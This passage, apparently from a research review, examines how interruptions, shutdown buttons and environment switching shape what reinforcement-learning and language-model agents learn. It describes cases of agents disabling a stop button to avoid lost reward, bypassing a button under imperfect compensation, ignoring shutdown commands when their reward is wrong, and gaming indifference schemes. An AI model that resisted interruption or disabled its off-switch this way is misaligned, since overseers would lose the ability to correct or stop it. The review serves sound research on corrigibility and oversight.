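| Hopping on one leg | 109 | 91 |

The agent could evidently learn from the timing of the interventions. In the hopping task, an overseer that could score only about 15 trained an agent that scored 108. However, the comparison doesn't separate the effect of timing from the effect of frequency, because the well-timed interventions became rarer as the agent improved. With a human overseer, a real robot arm learned in 20 minutes to fit a peg into a tight hole, and it succeeded in every test.

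This agent is designed to learn to avoid interruptions, which is what Orseau and Armstrong set out to prevent. The peg-fitting robot could avoid them only by working better. A robot that could also disable the button, or work where nobody was watching, would earn the same perfect score of 0 by doing so. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) raises a related concern about agents that learn their values from people. Such agents already have some values while they are learning new ones, and their existing values may give them a reason to manipulate the process.

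### Deleting the interrupted episodes

If learning from interruptions is risky, designers could discard every episode that contains one, but Orseau and Armstrong cite an example in which this makes an agent seek interruptions.

The agent makes one choice. Option *b* leads to a reward of 1/2 one step later. Option *a* leads to a fork, where chance decides between a reward of 2/3 and nothing, with equal probability. With discount factor γ, the true values are

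$$Q(b)=\frac{\gamma}{2},\qquad Q(a)=\gamma\left(\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac23+\tfrac12\cdot 0\right)=\frac{\gamma}{3}$$

so the agent should choose *b*. Now suppose that an overseer interrupts whenever the agent reaches the branch that pays nothing, and that the software deletes those episodes. In the remaining data, option *a* always pays 2/3. The agent estimates its value as 2γ/3, prefers it to *b*, and so walks into an interruption half the time. With γ = 0.9, the estimate for *a* rises from 0.3 to 0.6, while *b* stays at 0.45.

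More data wouldn't correct the error, because the deletions remove the same kind of episode every time. The size of the error depends on how often the overseer interrupts. If the overseer interrupts a fraction *q* of the visits to the bad branch, the estimate for *a* becomes (γ/3)/(1 − *q*/2), which exceeds γ/2 once *q* passes two thirds. Below that point, the agent overrates *a* but still makes the right choice.

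In the rain example, interruptions made a good option look bad, but here deleting them makes a bad option look good, because the overseer tends to step in when things are going badly. If the overseer mostly interrupted successful attempts, say to collect the finished work, deleting the interruptions would make the option look worse than it is.

### Episodes that end and episodes that someone cuts off

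The software could instead keep the steps that led up to the interruption. It must then assign a value to the last step, and that value depends on whether the episode ended on its own or somebody cut it off.

A robot that falls off a loading dock has reached a real end, since no further reward was available. A robot that an operator pauses in the middle of a job could have gone on earning. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, set out the two cases. If *r* is the last reward, *s′* the state the agent has just reached and *v* its estimate of that state's value, the agent should move its estimate for the previous state towards

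$$y=\begin{cases} r & \text{if the episode ended}\\ r+\gamma\, v(s') & \text{if someone cut it off}\end{cases}$$

With a reward of 1, a discount factor of 0.9 and a next state worth 10, the learning target is 1 if the episode ended and 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 if someone interrupted it. Software that records the interruption as an ending therefore sets the target 9 too low.

These errors grow as cut-offs become more frequent. A robot that earns a reward of 1 at every step indefinitely should learn a value of 10 at a discount factor of 0.9. If an overseer pauses it at random on one step in a hundred, and the software records each pause as an ending, the learned value settles at about 9.2. With a pause on one step in ten, it settles at 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.9), or about 5.3, which is what an uninterrupted agent with a discount factor of 0.81 would learn. Frequent pauses recorded as endings therefore make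 an agent more short-sighted than its designers intended.

Pardo and colleagues found such effects in several experiments. In a small grid, an agent could get a reward of 50 in one corner or 20 in the opposite one, but lost 1 per move, and a time limit stopped each attempt after three steps. The agent that treated the time limit as an ending always headed for the nearer goal, while the one that used the second target learned to head for the larger reward from anywhere on the grid. Someone watching the first agent might conclude that it had acquired a different goal, although both agents had the same reward function.

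Both agents used Q-learning, which Orseau and Armstrong proved to be safely interruptible. The proof doesn't rule out this failure, because in their model an interruption changes the agent's actions but never ends the episode.

The same correction helped a neural-network agent that Pardo and colleagues trained to hop in simulation. It practised in episodes of 200 steps but learned to keep hopping for at least a million. In another task, agents trained in 50-step episodes to push a cube to a series of targets. In runs of 1,000 steps, the corrected agent reached far more targets than the standard one.

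The correction also helped agents that store past steps and train on them repeatedly, as many do. In a second grid task, a larger store of past steps badly slowed learning when the software treated time limits as endings, but made almost no difference after the correction. Pardo and colleagues explain that where time runs out depends on how the agent behaves, so old records of time limits become misleading as its policy changes.

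An agent that can see the cut-off coming may exploit it. Pardo and colleagues told a hopping agent how much time remained and treated the time limit as a real end. The agent learned to throw itself forward in the last moments and fall, because the extra distance counted and the fall was not penalized. That is sensible in a race, but a robot that people stop at 2 a.m. every night might similarly learn to leave a mess just before then.

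All these experiments used time limits, which stop an agent wherever it is, and they measured performance rather than goals. Operators, by contrast, tend to stop a robot in particular places, such as a ramp. If the robot never gets past the ramp, *v*(*s′*) for the ramp remains a guess. Pardo and colleagues note that their method needs reliable predictions, and therefore enough exploration.

### Paying the agent for what it lost

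The term γ*v*(*s′*) is rather like compensation because it credits the agent with the future rewards that the cut-off took away. Separate research proposes such compensation for agents that plan ahead and might act to prevent an interruption.

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, suggested adjusting an agent's utility, its measure of how good an outcome is, so that it expects the same amount whether or not some event occurs. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, apply the idea to a shutdown button. If *U_N* is the agent's utility for normal work and *U_S* its utility for shutting down, then an agent that has taken action *a* receives, when someone presses the button, an extra payment of

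$$f(a)=\mathbb{E}[U_N\mid\text{no press};a]-\mathbb{E}[U_S\mid\text{press};a]$$

An agent that expects a utility of 10 from carrying on and 2 from shutting down gets an extra 8 if it shuts down, so it expects 10 either way. It won't give up any of its normal utility merely to make a press of the shutdown button more or less likely.

The method can also keep a later change of job from affecting how an agent does its current one. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a robot that gives wristbands to adults at the door of a concert and later serves drinks to anyone wearing one. If the robot plans for both jobs, it gives everybody a wristband, because that earns an average reward of 0.99 per guest, against about 0.50 for doing the door job properly. To cancel the benefit of handing out extra wristbands, the robot receives an extra reward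 at the changeover, equal to what it could still have expected under the old reward function minus what it expects under the new one. It then does the first job as if the second would never come, and still switches when it does.

Soares and colleagues found that indifference can create its own odd incentives. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so its expected reward from watching the toss is 5. But the agent could first build a small arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the compensating reward after a press is based on 10, and the agent expects 10 either way. It therefore builds the arm. The agent also won't give up even a tiny amount of reward to make sure that new machinery it builds obeys the button, because the compensation makes up for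 any loss from being shut down.

The compensatory reward is also hard to calculate. Designers may not know in advance what the agent will expect from carrying on, and Soares and colleagues point out that this can change greatly while the agent operates. Armstrong thought that the AI would be much better than people at sorting possible futures for the calculation, but that letting it do so could be dangerous. Armstrong and O'Rourke specify that the calculation must use the agent's own model of the world, even where that model is wrong. If the agent keeps learning, its model changes with every update, so the reward must be recalculated for each interruption.

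Small errors in compensating an agent for an interruption can change its behaviour. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) analyses a simple scheme that gives the agent a reward equal to whatever it expects at the moment it reaches the button. If the agent could get slightly more reward by bypassing the button, perhaps by using the button's parts for something else, it does so. If the compensation makes the agent exactly indifferent, its choice is often undefined.

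### When the reward function may be wrong

Carey also shows that an agent meant to learn from shutdown commands may fail to obey them. In one game, a robot is unsure what a person wants and treats her instructions as evidence, but there is a 10% chance that a programming error has reversed a sign in its reward function. When the error is present, the robot ignores the shutdown command half the time, causing a loss of 50. These failures reduce the average outcome by 2.5, which is more than the maximum of 2 that the person can gain from the robot. Hard-wiring the robot to obey the command raises the average outcome to 0.9, as long as the robot can't avoid the place where the command works. An agent that learns from interruptions therefore still needs a shutdown command that works when its learning has gone wrong.

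Orseau and Armstrong avoid this difficulty by assuming a correct reward function, so the agent has nothing to learn from an interruption about what it should pursue. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people can't write down exactly what they want, so the agent has to treat their interventions as evidence. If the warehouse robot's reward already accounts for everything its owners care about, it should disregard the fact that they carried it in from the rain. But that intervention may be the robot's only evidence that its owners want to prevent water damage if they left this out of the reward.

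## What does switching do to an agent's beliefs about the world?

An agent that is compensated for an interruption still experiences it. *Enter the Matrix* (Riedl and Harrison, 2017) proposed hiding the interruption instead. Its stop button moves the agent into a simulation of its workplace while a person drives its body out of danger. The agent keeps working and collecting reward there, so it never learns to associate the button with lost reward. The method protects the agent's behaviour by giving it false beliefs about the world, including where its body is. Switches that aren't hidden can also change what an agent predicts, and in that case we can calculate the effect of the switching rate.

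### A button that swaps the world

When someone presses the button, the software disconnects the agent from the robot's sensors and feeds it data from a virtual copy of the scene. The agent's motor commands go to a virtual body. The real body halts, and an operator can steer it by remote control.

Riedl and Harrison considered simpler remedies and found problems with each. Turning off learning during an interruption doesn't restore the reward the agent would have earned in that time. Hiding the button doesn't work either, because an agent that doesn't know the button exists can still learn that locking a door leads to longer trials. Compensating the agent for lost reward, as the indifference methods do, requires giving exactly the right amount in exactly the right states.

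The simulation has to match reality closely. If the task is harder in the simulation, the agent may come to associate the button with poor results. If it is easier, the agent may learn to get itself interrupted.

Giving control back is the difficult part, because the operator may have left the body on the far side of the building. An agent that suddenly found itself there would lose reward on the way back to its job, and could learn from that loss to disable the button. Riedl and Harrison therefore return control in two phases:

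1. The software makes a copy of the agent. One copy drives the real body with a frozen policy, without exploring or learning. The other stays in the simulation, where it keeps working and learning. This continues until the real body reaches a state that gives the highest reward the agent has ever received in a single step.
2. The software ends the simulated copy, transfers its value table to the copy in the real body and turns learning back on.

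Riedl and Harrison insist on the highest reward because of how Q-learning updates values. If the agent returned to a less rewarding state, the update would lower the value of the last state it saw in the simulation, and even a small reduction could in theory make disabling the button worthwhile. The opposite error can occur if the simulated copy is in an unrewarding state at the moment of return, because the jump to a better state raises the value of the one it left. Riedl and Harrison argue that this won't lead the agent to press its own button, provided the button is far enough away and walking there carries a penalty.

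### What the agent learned in the grid

They tested the method on a Q-learning agent in a small grid. The agent earns 10 points for every step it spends in one cell, which represents its job, and loses 1 point for every step elsewhere. A simulated person walks around the grid and presses a button in another cell, and each press sends the agent away from its job in a random direction. The agent can disable the button by taking a special action in that cell. Training lasted 10,000 trials of 1,000 steps each, and a person who used the button pressed it 50 times per trial.

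The reward totals also tell us how many steps the agent spent, as far as it could tell, in the job cell.

| Condition | Reward per trial | Steps in the job cell | Disabled the button? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interruptions | 9,967 | 997 | No |
| Interruptions only after training | 5,655 | 605 | No |
| Interruptions during training, ordinary button | 9,945 | 995 | Yes |
| Simulation with two-phase return | 9,967 | 997 | No |
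| Simulation with immediate return | 9,758 | 978 | No |

The agent gave up two steps of work to disable the ordinary button and so avoided losing almost 400. Orseau and Armstrong's proof for Q-learning probably doesn't apply here, because this agent finds itself in a different cell, as if the environment had moved it.

The agent with the full method received exactly the same reward as an uninterrupted agent. But its body spent 263 steps of the trial under remote control or walking back, so it did at most 737 steps of real work while collecting reward for 997. It learned the same policy as the uninterrupted agent, but a robot in its position that counted the boxes it had stacked would have the wrong total.

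The immediate return looks almost as good in the table, but it failed in a slightly different grid. Riedl and Harrison moved the button up by one cell and stopped penalizing the agent for steps outside the job cell. The agent with the immediate return then disabled the button every time. It earned 9,970, or 997 steps' worth of reward, so it lost almost no reward by disabling the button. With the two-phase return, the agent left the button alone in this layout too.

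Riedl and Harrison do not prove that the full method always works. Their tests used a perfect simulation of a grid, and a warehouse would be harder to copy. The frozen policy must already be good enough for the agent to find its way back. The method also fails if the agent can inspect or alter the code that redirects its sensors, or if it works out which environment it is in.

### When jumps are too frequent to be noise

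A Q-learning agent doesn't predict which state comes next, so a sudden change of place doesn't contradict its expectations. A model-based agent does make such predictions, and it would learn that any state occasionally turns into some other, distant one. Riedl and Harrison expected this to do no harm as long as interruptions are infrequent, because the jumps "will be treated as noise". They didn't test this, but a short calculation shows how infrequent the jumps must be.

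Suppose that on each step there is a chance *e* that the agent lands in a place that has nothing to do with where it was or what it did. Let ν(*s′*) be the probability that this place is *s′*. If *P* describes how the world normally responds to the agent's actions, then an agent that models its experience correctly learns

$$P_e(s'\mid s,a)=(1-e)\,P(s'\mid s,a)+e\,\nu(s')$$

Let *R*(*s*, *a*) be the immediate reward and *V*(*s′*) the value of the best action available in *s′*. The agent's value for an action is then

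$$Q(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma(1-e)\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')+\gamma e\sum_{s'}\nu(s')\,V(s')$$

The last term is the same for every state and action, so it raises all the values equally and never changes which action is best. Dropping it leaves the planning problem of an agent that nobody moves and whose discount factor is γ(1 − *e*). Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues proved this equivalence in *Rethinking Discount Regularization* (2024) while studying designers who shorten an agent's horizon on purpose.

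The agent therefore looks about 1/(1 − γ(1 − *e*)) steps ahead. With γ = 0.99, a jump on one step in a thousand shortens the horizon from 100 steps to 91, which supports Riedl and Harrison's remark. A jump on one step in a hundred shortens it to about 50 steps, and a jump on one in twenty shortens it to about 17.

Suppose a robot can either take a quick job that gives a reward of 1 now or start a slow job that gives a reward of 2 in 40 steps, with no other rewards in the meantime. With γ = 0.99, the slow job is worth 2 × 0.99⁴⁰, or about 1.34, so the robot chooses it. If a jump occurs on one step in a hundred, the slow job is worth about 0.90, so the robot chooses the quick one.

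Whether jumps count as rare depends on how far ahead the agent plans. If the average gap between jumps is about as long as the agent's planning horizon, the jumps cut that horizon in half. An agent with a discount factor of 0.999 would normally look 1,000 steps ahead, but with an average of one jump per hundred steps, it looks only 91 steps ahead.

In Riedl and Harrison's grid, 50 presses per trial means one every 20 steps, which is not rare for an agent with a horizon of 100. But the grid would probably not have exposed the problem even in a model-based agent, because the job was only three steps from the start, well within a horizon of 17. The two-phase return can also remove the jump from the agent's experience, because the agent notices no change of place if both copies are in the job cell when control passes back.

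An agent that overseers keep moving between environments is right to plan less far ahead, since its actions have less influence on where it will be later. Software that wrongly records pauses as endings shortens an agent's horizon by the same formula, but correcting the records solves that problem, whereas here they are already accurate. The agent's horizon becomes too short once the overseers stop moving it. Suppose it estimates the chance of a jump from its whole history of 100,000 steps, with a jump on one in twenty. It would need another 400,000 steps without a jump for the estimate to fall to one in a hundred. In the meantime it would keep choosing quick jobs over better slow ones, although its goals hadn't changed.

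### What the calculation assumes

The chance of a jump must be the same everywhere, whatever the agent does. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) discusses a similar condition. A discount factor can represent the chance that someone shuts a robot down, but it may be inaccurate if that chance depends on the robot's state or actions. If operators mostly interrupt a robot near a ramp, the robot has a reason to avoid the ramp, and its horizon elsewhere may barely change.

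The agent's destination must also be unrelated to what it was doing, but it need not be random. A robot meets this condition if people always carry it back to the same charging dock, or if its overseers reset it to a fixed starting point at unpredictable moments. By contrast, an operator who nudges the robot a metre to one side hardly disturbs its plans.

The theorem covers worlds with a finite number of states and agents that plan perfectly. The calculation also takes *e* to be constant and known. An agent that is unsure of the rate discounts the future differently, as the derivation in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) shows. If its uncertainty follows a gamma distribution, a common choice for unknown rates, then the probability it assigns to *t* steps without a jump is

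$$S(t)=\frac{1}{(1+t/\beta)^{\alpha}}$$

where α and β set the shape of the distribution and α/β is the average rate. With α = 1 and β = 20, the average is one jump every 20 steps. This agent gives itself a 17% chance of going 100 steps undisturbed, while an agent certain of the same average rate puts the chance below 1%. Uncertainty about the overseers' habits therefore preserves some of the agent's concern for the distant future.

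A shorter horizon can even help an agent whose model is poor, since errors in the model build up over a long plan. Arumugam, Abel and colleagues tested this in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) by generating random ten-state worlds and estimating a model of each from between 5 and 50 short runs. The true discount factor was 0.99, but plans made with an intermediate one worked best. The best discount factor rose as the data increased, a pattern that also appears in *POMRL* (2022). Frequent jumps early in training may therefore do little harm, or some good. But the benefit shrinks as the model improves, and the jumps keep the horizon short for as long as they continue. A shorter horizon is also a crude safeguard because, as Rathnam and colleagues' analysis implies, a lower discount factor weakens every prediction by the same fraction, regardless of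 how many observations support it.

### Beliefs kept in writing

Many language-model agents have fixed weights and keep what they learn in notes. After a task, the model condenses the record of what it did into a lesson, adds the lesson to a file and revises the existing notes. It reads the file before the next task. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* that repeated revision can make these notes worse than having none.

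Zhang and colleagues used ARC-AGI-style puzzles, in which the solver sees pairs of coloured grids and must find the rule that turns one into the other. GPT-5.4 solved all 19 puzzles in one set without notes. It then wrote notes on the same puzzles, with the correct solutions supplied, and revised them after each puzzle. By the tenth round it solved only 10 of the 19. When it wrote its notes on the whole set at once, it still solved at least 18. The gap was smaller over ten repeats of the experiment, with the model averaging 56% when it revised its notes after every puzzle and 70% when it wrote them in one batch.

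The agent had no new task, so rewriting notes can do damage on its own. Results from a wider set of 33 puzzles also suggest this. The model averaged 58.5% without notes, 55.1% after one pass of note-taking and 38.5% after ten. Zhang and colleagues selected these puzzles because the model could often solve them without notes, which inflates the first figure, but that can't explain the fall between the first pass and the tenth.

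The decline also appeared in four stronger models that Zhang and colleagues tested on 50 puzzles. The models managed their own notes through a coding agent and could inspect, revise and delete entries. All four improved at first and then got worse. After 400 steps, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored below their results without notes, and GLM 5.2 matched its own. Claude Sonnet 5 was still 8 points ahead, down from a peak of 18.

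### How much of the damage comes from switching?

The best evidence that switching adds to the damage comes from ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. GPT-5.4 wrote a good set of notes, which a weaker model, GPT-5-nano, then revised in batches. The notes deteriorated faster when each batch mixed several kinds of chore than when it contained only one. This comes close to a test of the switching rate, because the task changes within every revision in the mixed condition and only between revisions in the other. However, Zhang and colleagues measured how well other models performed with the notes, not what any agent had come to pursue.

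The model tended to merge lessons from different chores. One ALFWorld chore is to pick up an object and put it somewhere, and another is to clean the object first. The more often the model distilled notes from one type of chore, the more those notes interfered with the other. In the puzzle experiments, a single change of task was enough to overwrite part of the notes.

Zhang and colleagues also ran an agent through a sequence of 15 tasks in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of simple laboratory work. In one condition the agent's notes drew on every task so far, and in the other it wrote fresh notes from the current task alone. The agent with cumulative notes finished 203 points behind the agent with fresh notes. In ratings by a language model, overgeneralised entries accumulated about five times as fast in the cumulative notes as in the fresh ones, and useless entries about 20 times as fast.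 One overgeneralised note recommended a lighter, a fire or an oven for changing the state of a substance, which is wrong when the task is to freeze it.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of switching, because the cumulative notes also condensed more material and the fresh notes had the advantage of covering only the current task. In a cleaner control, the agent would rewrite its notes as often and from as many records, but without ever changing task. None of the experiments included this control, so how much of the 203 points switching caused is unknown.

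Another experiment does show which part of the rewriting is harmful. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 work through a stream of six kinds of puzzles, updating its notes after each puzzle, and varied what changes an update could make. Without any memory, the model solved 38.6% of the test puzzles.

| What the agent does after each puzzle | Test puzzles solved after 400 steps |
|---|---|
| Rewrites its existing notes | 43.2% |
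| Adds notes, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Adds and deletes notes but never edits them | 64.0% |
| Adds notes, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keeps the raw records and writes no notes | 76.6% |

Editing old notes hurt performance, as did reading them while writing new ones, because early mistakes shaped later lessons. The model lost some information when it first summarised a puzzle, since it did worse with even the best notes than with the raw records. Deleting notes seemed to help.

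How often an agent revises its notes matters separately from how often its tasks change. When the model revised its notes after every 32 puzzles instead of after every puzzle, it made about a dozen revisions rather than 400 and solved 59.0% of the test puzzles instead of 43.2%. Larger batches helped even though the stream mixed different kinds of puzzle. In ALFWorld, sorting the records by type of chore before summarising them also produced better notes. Overseers who often reassign an agent could therefore have it save its raw records, sort them by task and revise its notes only occasionally.

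An agent's notes can also go wrong when it stays on one kind of task. When Zhang and colleagues repeatedly gave a model puzzles from a single family, it kept solving those exact puzzles but failed on simple variations. Its notes had come to describe the examples instead of the rule behind them.

Some rewriting does improve an agent's memory. In *Can an LLM dream?* (2026), an agent with a text memory ended with 76% recall when the memory was rewritten cleanly and 14% when it was not rewritten. Even with details deliberately corrupted at a rate of 40%, recall was 60%. *Auto-Dreamer* (2026) describes a system trained to reorganise an agent's memories between sessions, and a single rewrite improved an existing store. These results are compatible with Zhang and colleagues' findings, because recalling what happened is a different test from applying a general lesson to a new puzzle, and a system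 trained to rewrite memories occasionally may avoid errors that build up when an untrained one rewrites them after every task.

A false note can also change behaviour in a way that looks like a new goal. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, one of an agent's eight notes was to go to the next page of results if nothing suitable appeared, with no guidance on when to stop. Over 50 shopping tasks, GPT-5.4-mini turned the page 421 times, bought something in 14 tasks and succeeded in 7. An observer might have concluded that it preferred browsing to buying. After Zhang and colleagues deleted that one note, it turned the page 181 times, bought something in 21 tasks and succeeded in 14. They ran each version only once, but a second model also improved when they removed the note.

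## Do frequent switches cause more forgetting than rare ones?

For a fixed amount of training, agents usually forget less when switches are frequent than when they are rare. But if two environments reward opposite behaviour and the agent can't tell them apart, frequent switching leaves it with a compromise that suits neither.

### Opposite demands on one number

Suppose a single number controls how closely the warehouse robot passes people. In the warehouse, a reward for speed pushes the number towards +1, or passing close. In the simulation, a penalty for near misses pushes it towards −1, or keeping well clear. Each update moves the number a fraction *a* of the way to the current target, so *n* updates shrink its distance from that target to a fraction *r* = (1 − *a*)^*n* of the starting distance.

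If all phases are equally long, the number settles into a swing between −*m* and *m*. A warehouse phase then begins with a gap of 1 + *m* and ends with a gap of 1 − *m*. So 1 − *m* = *r*(1 + *m*), which gives

$$m=\frac{1-r}{1+r},\qquad r=(1-a)^n$$

With *a* = 0.01, the number ends each phase at 0.05 times the target if phases last 10 updates, 0.46 times if they last 100, and almost 1 times if they last 1,000. Fast switching averages the two demands, so the robot passes people at an intermediate distance in both environments. With slow switching, the robot adapts fully to its latest environment and forgets the other one.

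Whether a phase is long or short depends on how fast the agent learns. For small steps, *r* is close to e^(−*an*), so only the product of step size and phase length matters. A robot that learns ten times more slowly reaches 0.46 after 1,000 updates instead of 100.

Oversight rarely takes up half of an agent's training, so suppose the simulation accounts for one update in ten, and an identical agent trained without interruption would stay at +1. If nine warehouse updates alternate with one simulated update, the number stays near 0.8. If the phases last 900 and 100 updates, it falls to −0.27 by the end of each simulated phase, and with 9,000 and 1,000 it falls to −1. From there, it climbs back above 0.9 within about 300 warehouse updates.

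The average over a whole cycle is 0.8 in all three cases, because the upward and downward moves have to cancel. In this simple model, the switching rate doesn't change the average distortion. It determines whether the robot is either always slightly off, or behaves normally most of the time and badly for a while after each return.

### Environments that one policy could satisfy

Often the environments' demands don't conflict, so a single policy could serve them all. In *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022) analysed this case for linear models, which predict by multiplying each input by a weight and adding up the results. Their example is a pedestrian detector that engineers train in one country after another.

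If a model has more weights than a task needs, infinitely many settings of the weights solve that task perfectly. Training until the error reaches zero moves the model from its current weights to the nearest of those settings, a step called a projection. With two weights, the perfect settings for each task form a line, and the point where the two lines cross solves both tasks. Training on each task in turn moves the model back and forth between the lines and closer to the crossing each time, a process called alternating projection.

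If the lines meet at an angle θ, each visit multiplies the distance to the crossing by cos θ, and a full cycle of two visits multiplies it by cos²θ. Each cycle therefore shrinks the distance by 75% at 60 degrees, but by only 3% at 10 degrees.

Evron and colleagues measure forgetting as the average squared error on the tasks seen so far, scaled so that it can't exceed 1. For two tasks with a single angle between them, forgetting after *k* visits, with *k* even, is at most

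$$\tfrac12\,(\cos^2\theta)^{k-1}\,(1-\cos^2\theta)$$

After one cycle, this limit is 0.125 at 45 degrees and 0.015 at 10 degrees. After ten cycles, it is nearly zero at 45 degrees but still 0.008 at 10 degrees. Forgetting between similar tasks therefore starts small but takes longest to disappear. In reinforcement learning, however, Graham (2023), in *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, trained Q-learning agents to find short paths through networks of points and found no statistically significant effect of task similarity on its own.

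For *T* tasks in a repeating cycle, Evron and colleagues proved that forgetting is at most about

$$T^2\,\min\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{k}},\ \frac{d}{k}\right)$$

Here *d* is the number of weights and *k* is the number of visits to tasks, not updates. With four tasks and 1,000 weights, the bound is 0.16 after 10,000 visits. It is uninformative before visit 256 because it exceeds 1 until then. The proof assumes that one setting of the weights solves every task, that training on each task continues until the error is zero, and, for three or more tasks, that *k* exceeds *T*². The bound applies to prediction errors, so it would apply to goals only if a network stored them in a similarly linear way.

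Swartworth, Needell and colleagues (2023) tightened the bound in *Nearly Optimal Bounds for Cyclic Forgetting*, proving that after *m* passes through the cycle, forgetting is at most a constant times *T*²/*m*, however many weights the model has. Bounds for random orders don't have the *T*² factor. *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* (2025) gave the first such bound that doesn't grow with the number of weights, and *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (2026) improved it to a constant divided by *k*. The same rate follows from a result on random projections in *How AI settled the complexity of the oldest SGD algorithm* (2026).

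All these guarantees need either repeated visits or a random order. Evron and colleagues constructed sequences in which a model that sees each task only once forgets nearly everything. An overseer might try to cover the widest range of environments by always picking the one least like the last. *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?* (2025) shows that a single pass in such an order can leave forgetting that doesn't shrink as the number of tasks grows, while allowing repeats restores a bound on forgetting.

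The theorems are stated in terms of the number of visits. When total training is fixed, shorter phases allow more visits, so they should help, at least until each phase is too short for the model to learn much. We can check this by training a two-weight model for a total of 100,000 updates, with the same step size as the robot above (0.01).

| Updates per phase | Opposite targets: where the number ends each phase | Compatible tasks 10 degrees apart: largest share of the initial distance left at the end |
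|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | under 0.1% |
| 100 | 0.46 | under 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 22% |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 87% |

When the tasks are compatible, phases of 10 or 100 updates bring the model almost exactly to the shared solution, but phases of 10,000 updates leave it far from that solution. When the targets are opposed, no shared solution exists, and short phases only keep the number near the average of the targets.

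### Experiments that vary the length of a phase

*Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a direct test in reinforcement learning. They trained agents on three standard control problems: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a two-part pendulum, and driving a weak car up a hill. Each new task added a different fixed error to the agent's observations, and the agent was not told that the task had changed. The task changed every 50, 200 or 400 generations (rounds of training), and training always lasted 4,000 generations in total.

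Longer phases caused more forgetting in all three problems, averaged over the learning methods. Nisioti and colleagues explain that an agent specialises more the longer it trains on one task. Performance at the end of each phase hardly depended on phase length, so most of the result can't be explained by agents learning less in shorter phases and having less to forget. Performance did depend on phase length in the car problem, where the agent gets no useful feedback until the car reaches the top of the hill and needs many updates to find the top again after a switch.

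Because the total amount of training was fixed, shortening the phases also raised their number from 10 to 80, so the experiment can't separate the effect of phase length from that of the number of switches. Overseers face the same trade-off if an agent's total training time is fixed. The tested phases were also very long by overseers' standards. Even the shortest gave the main reinforcement-learning method about 120,000 small weight updates, whereas the two-armed robot that Gu and colleagues trained received about 190 updates between restarts.

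That method was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient algorithm. In another test, Nisioti and colleagues kept PPO's phases and data the same but varied the number of weight adjustments per phase over a 32-fold range. This changed how often switches occurred relative to learning, but not relative to time. In seven of nine settings, learning and forgetting changed together, roughly one for one. Slowing PPO's learning would therefore reduce what it forgets at a switch, but mainly by reducing what it learns beforehand.

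*Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) varied how often a value-learning agent updated itself while balancing a pole, with no change of task. Forgetting became highly unstable when the agent updated too often, but updating too rarely also caused large shifts in the data it was learning from. Some of what looks like the effect of a switch may therefore come from the agent's own changing behaviour, which is another reason to compare a switched agent with an otherwise identical one that stays in the same environment.

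### Two tasks in alternation

Nisioti and colleagues also alternated two tasks ten times each, again without telling the agent. They measured forgetting as the drop in performance on one task after the agent's next phase on the other. Forgetting differed greatly between learning methods.

PPO often lost plasticity and barely changed its policy at a switch. Three variants designed to keep a network adaptable did better on new tasks. One pulls the weights towards their starting values, another resets inactive units, and the third limits interference between situations. But each variant forgot more than ordinary PPO in over half of the 18 settings, which included alternating pairs and longer sequences.

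Evolution strategies, which shift a policy's weights towards altered copies that score well, most often achieved a good balance between learning new tasks and retaining old ones. In eight of the 18 settings, they had the best score for learning minus forgetting and significantly outperformed every reinforcement-learning method. No reinforcement-learning method achieved the equivalent in any setting. A genetic algorithm, which keeps the best individual policies and mutates them, was most often the best at learning new tasks but forgot more than evolution strategies in every setting.

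Nisioti and colleagues attribute the difference to how much a policy's weights can change before it fails. Evolution strategies tend to find policies that still work after moderate random changes to their weights. The range of weights that solves one task is then more likely to overlap with the range that solves the next, so the agent can adapt while keeping weights that solve both. This overlap resembles the point where Evron and colleagues' lines cross, but it is a region rather than a single point. Across methods, the share of randomly altered policies that solved both tasks correlated with the balance between learning and forgetting.

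Even when the solutions to two tasks overlap, an agent may not stay in the overlap. In a simplified problem with two weights and a switch every 100 generations, evolution strategies found the region where both tasks were solved and stayed there. The genetic algorithm also found it, but ended there in only 1 of 24 runs, because selection did not favor policies that solved both tasks over those that solved only the current one. With much smaller mutations, it ended there in 21 of 24 runs.

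In the setting most like the robot with opposite targets, each switch reversed the agent's controls, so the same observation called for the opposite action. On the pendulum and the car, evolution strategies learned one arrangement of the controls but never the other. PPO and two related algorithms did the same on the car. Only the genetic algorithm fully learned both arrangements, and it forgot each one while relearning the other.

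These agents didn't settle on the average implied by the formula for *m*. A neural network can get stuck on the first behaviour that works, especially if the second environment gives it too little feedback to change. It then scores well on forgetting because it never learned the second task and so has no skill at it to lose. Nisioti and colleagues excluded such agents when they picked the best methods. An overseer who looked only at forgetting could instead conclude that the agent was coping well with the switches.

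### From one long phase to a new task every episode

*Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues, 2026) compared two extremes of switching frequency. A simulated car had to learn to park in spaces at four different angles. In one condition, it trained on each angle for 500,000 steps before moving to the next. In the other, the software picked an angle at random for each attempt. Both conditions ran for 2 million steps in total.

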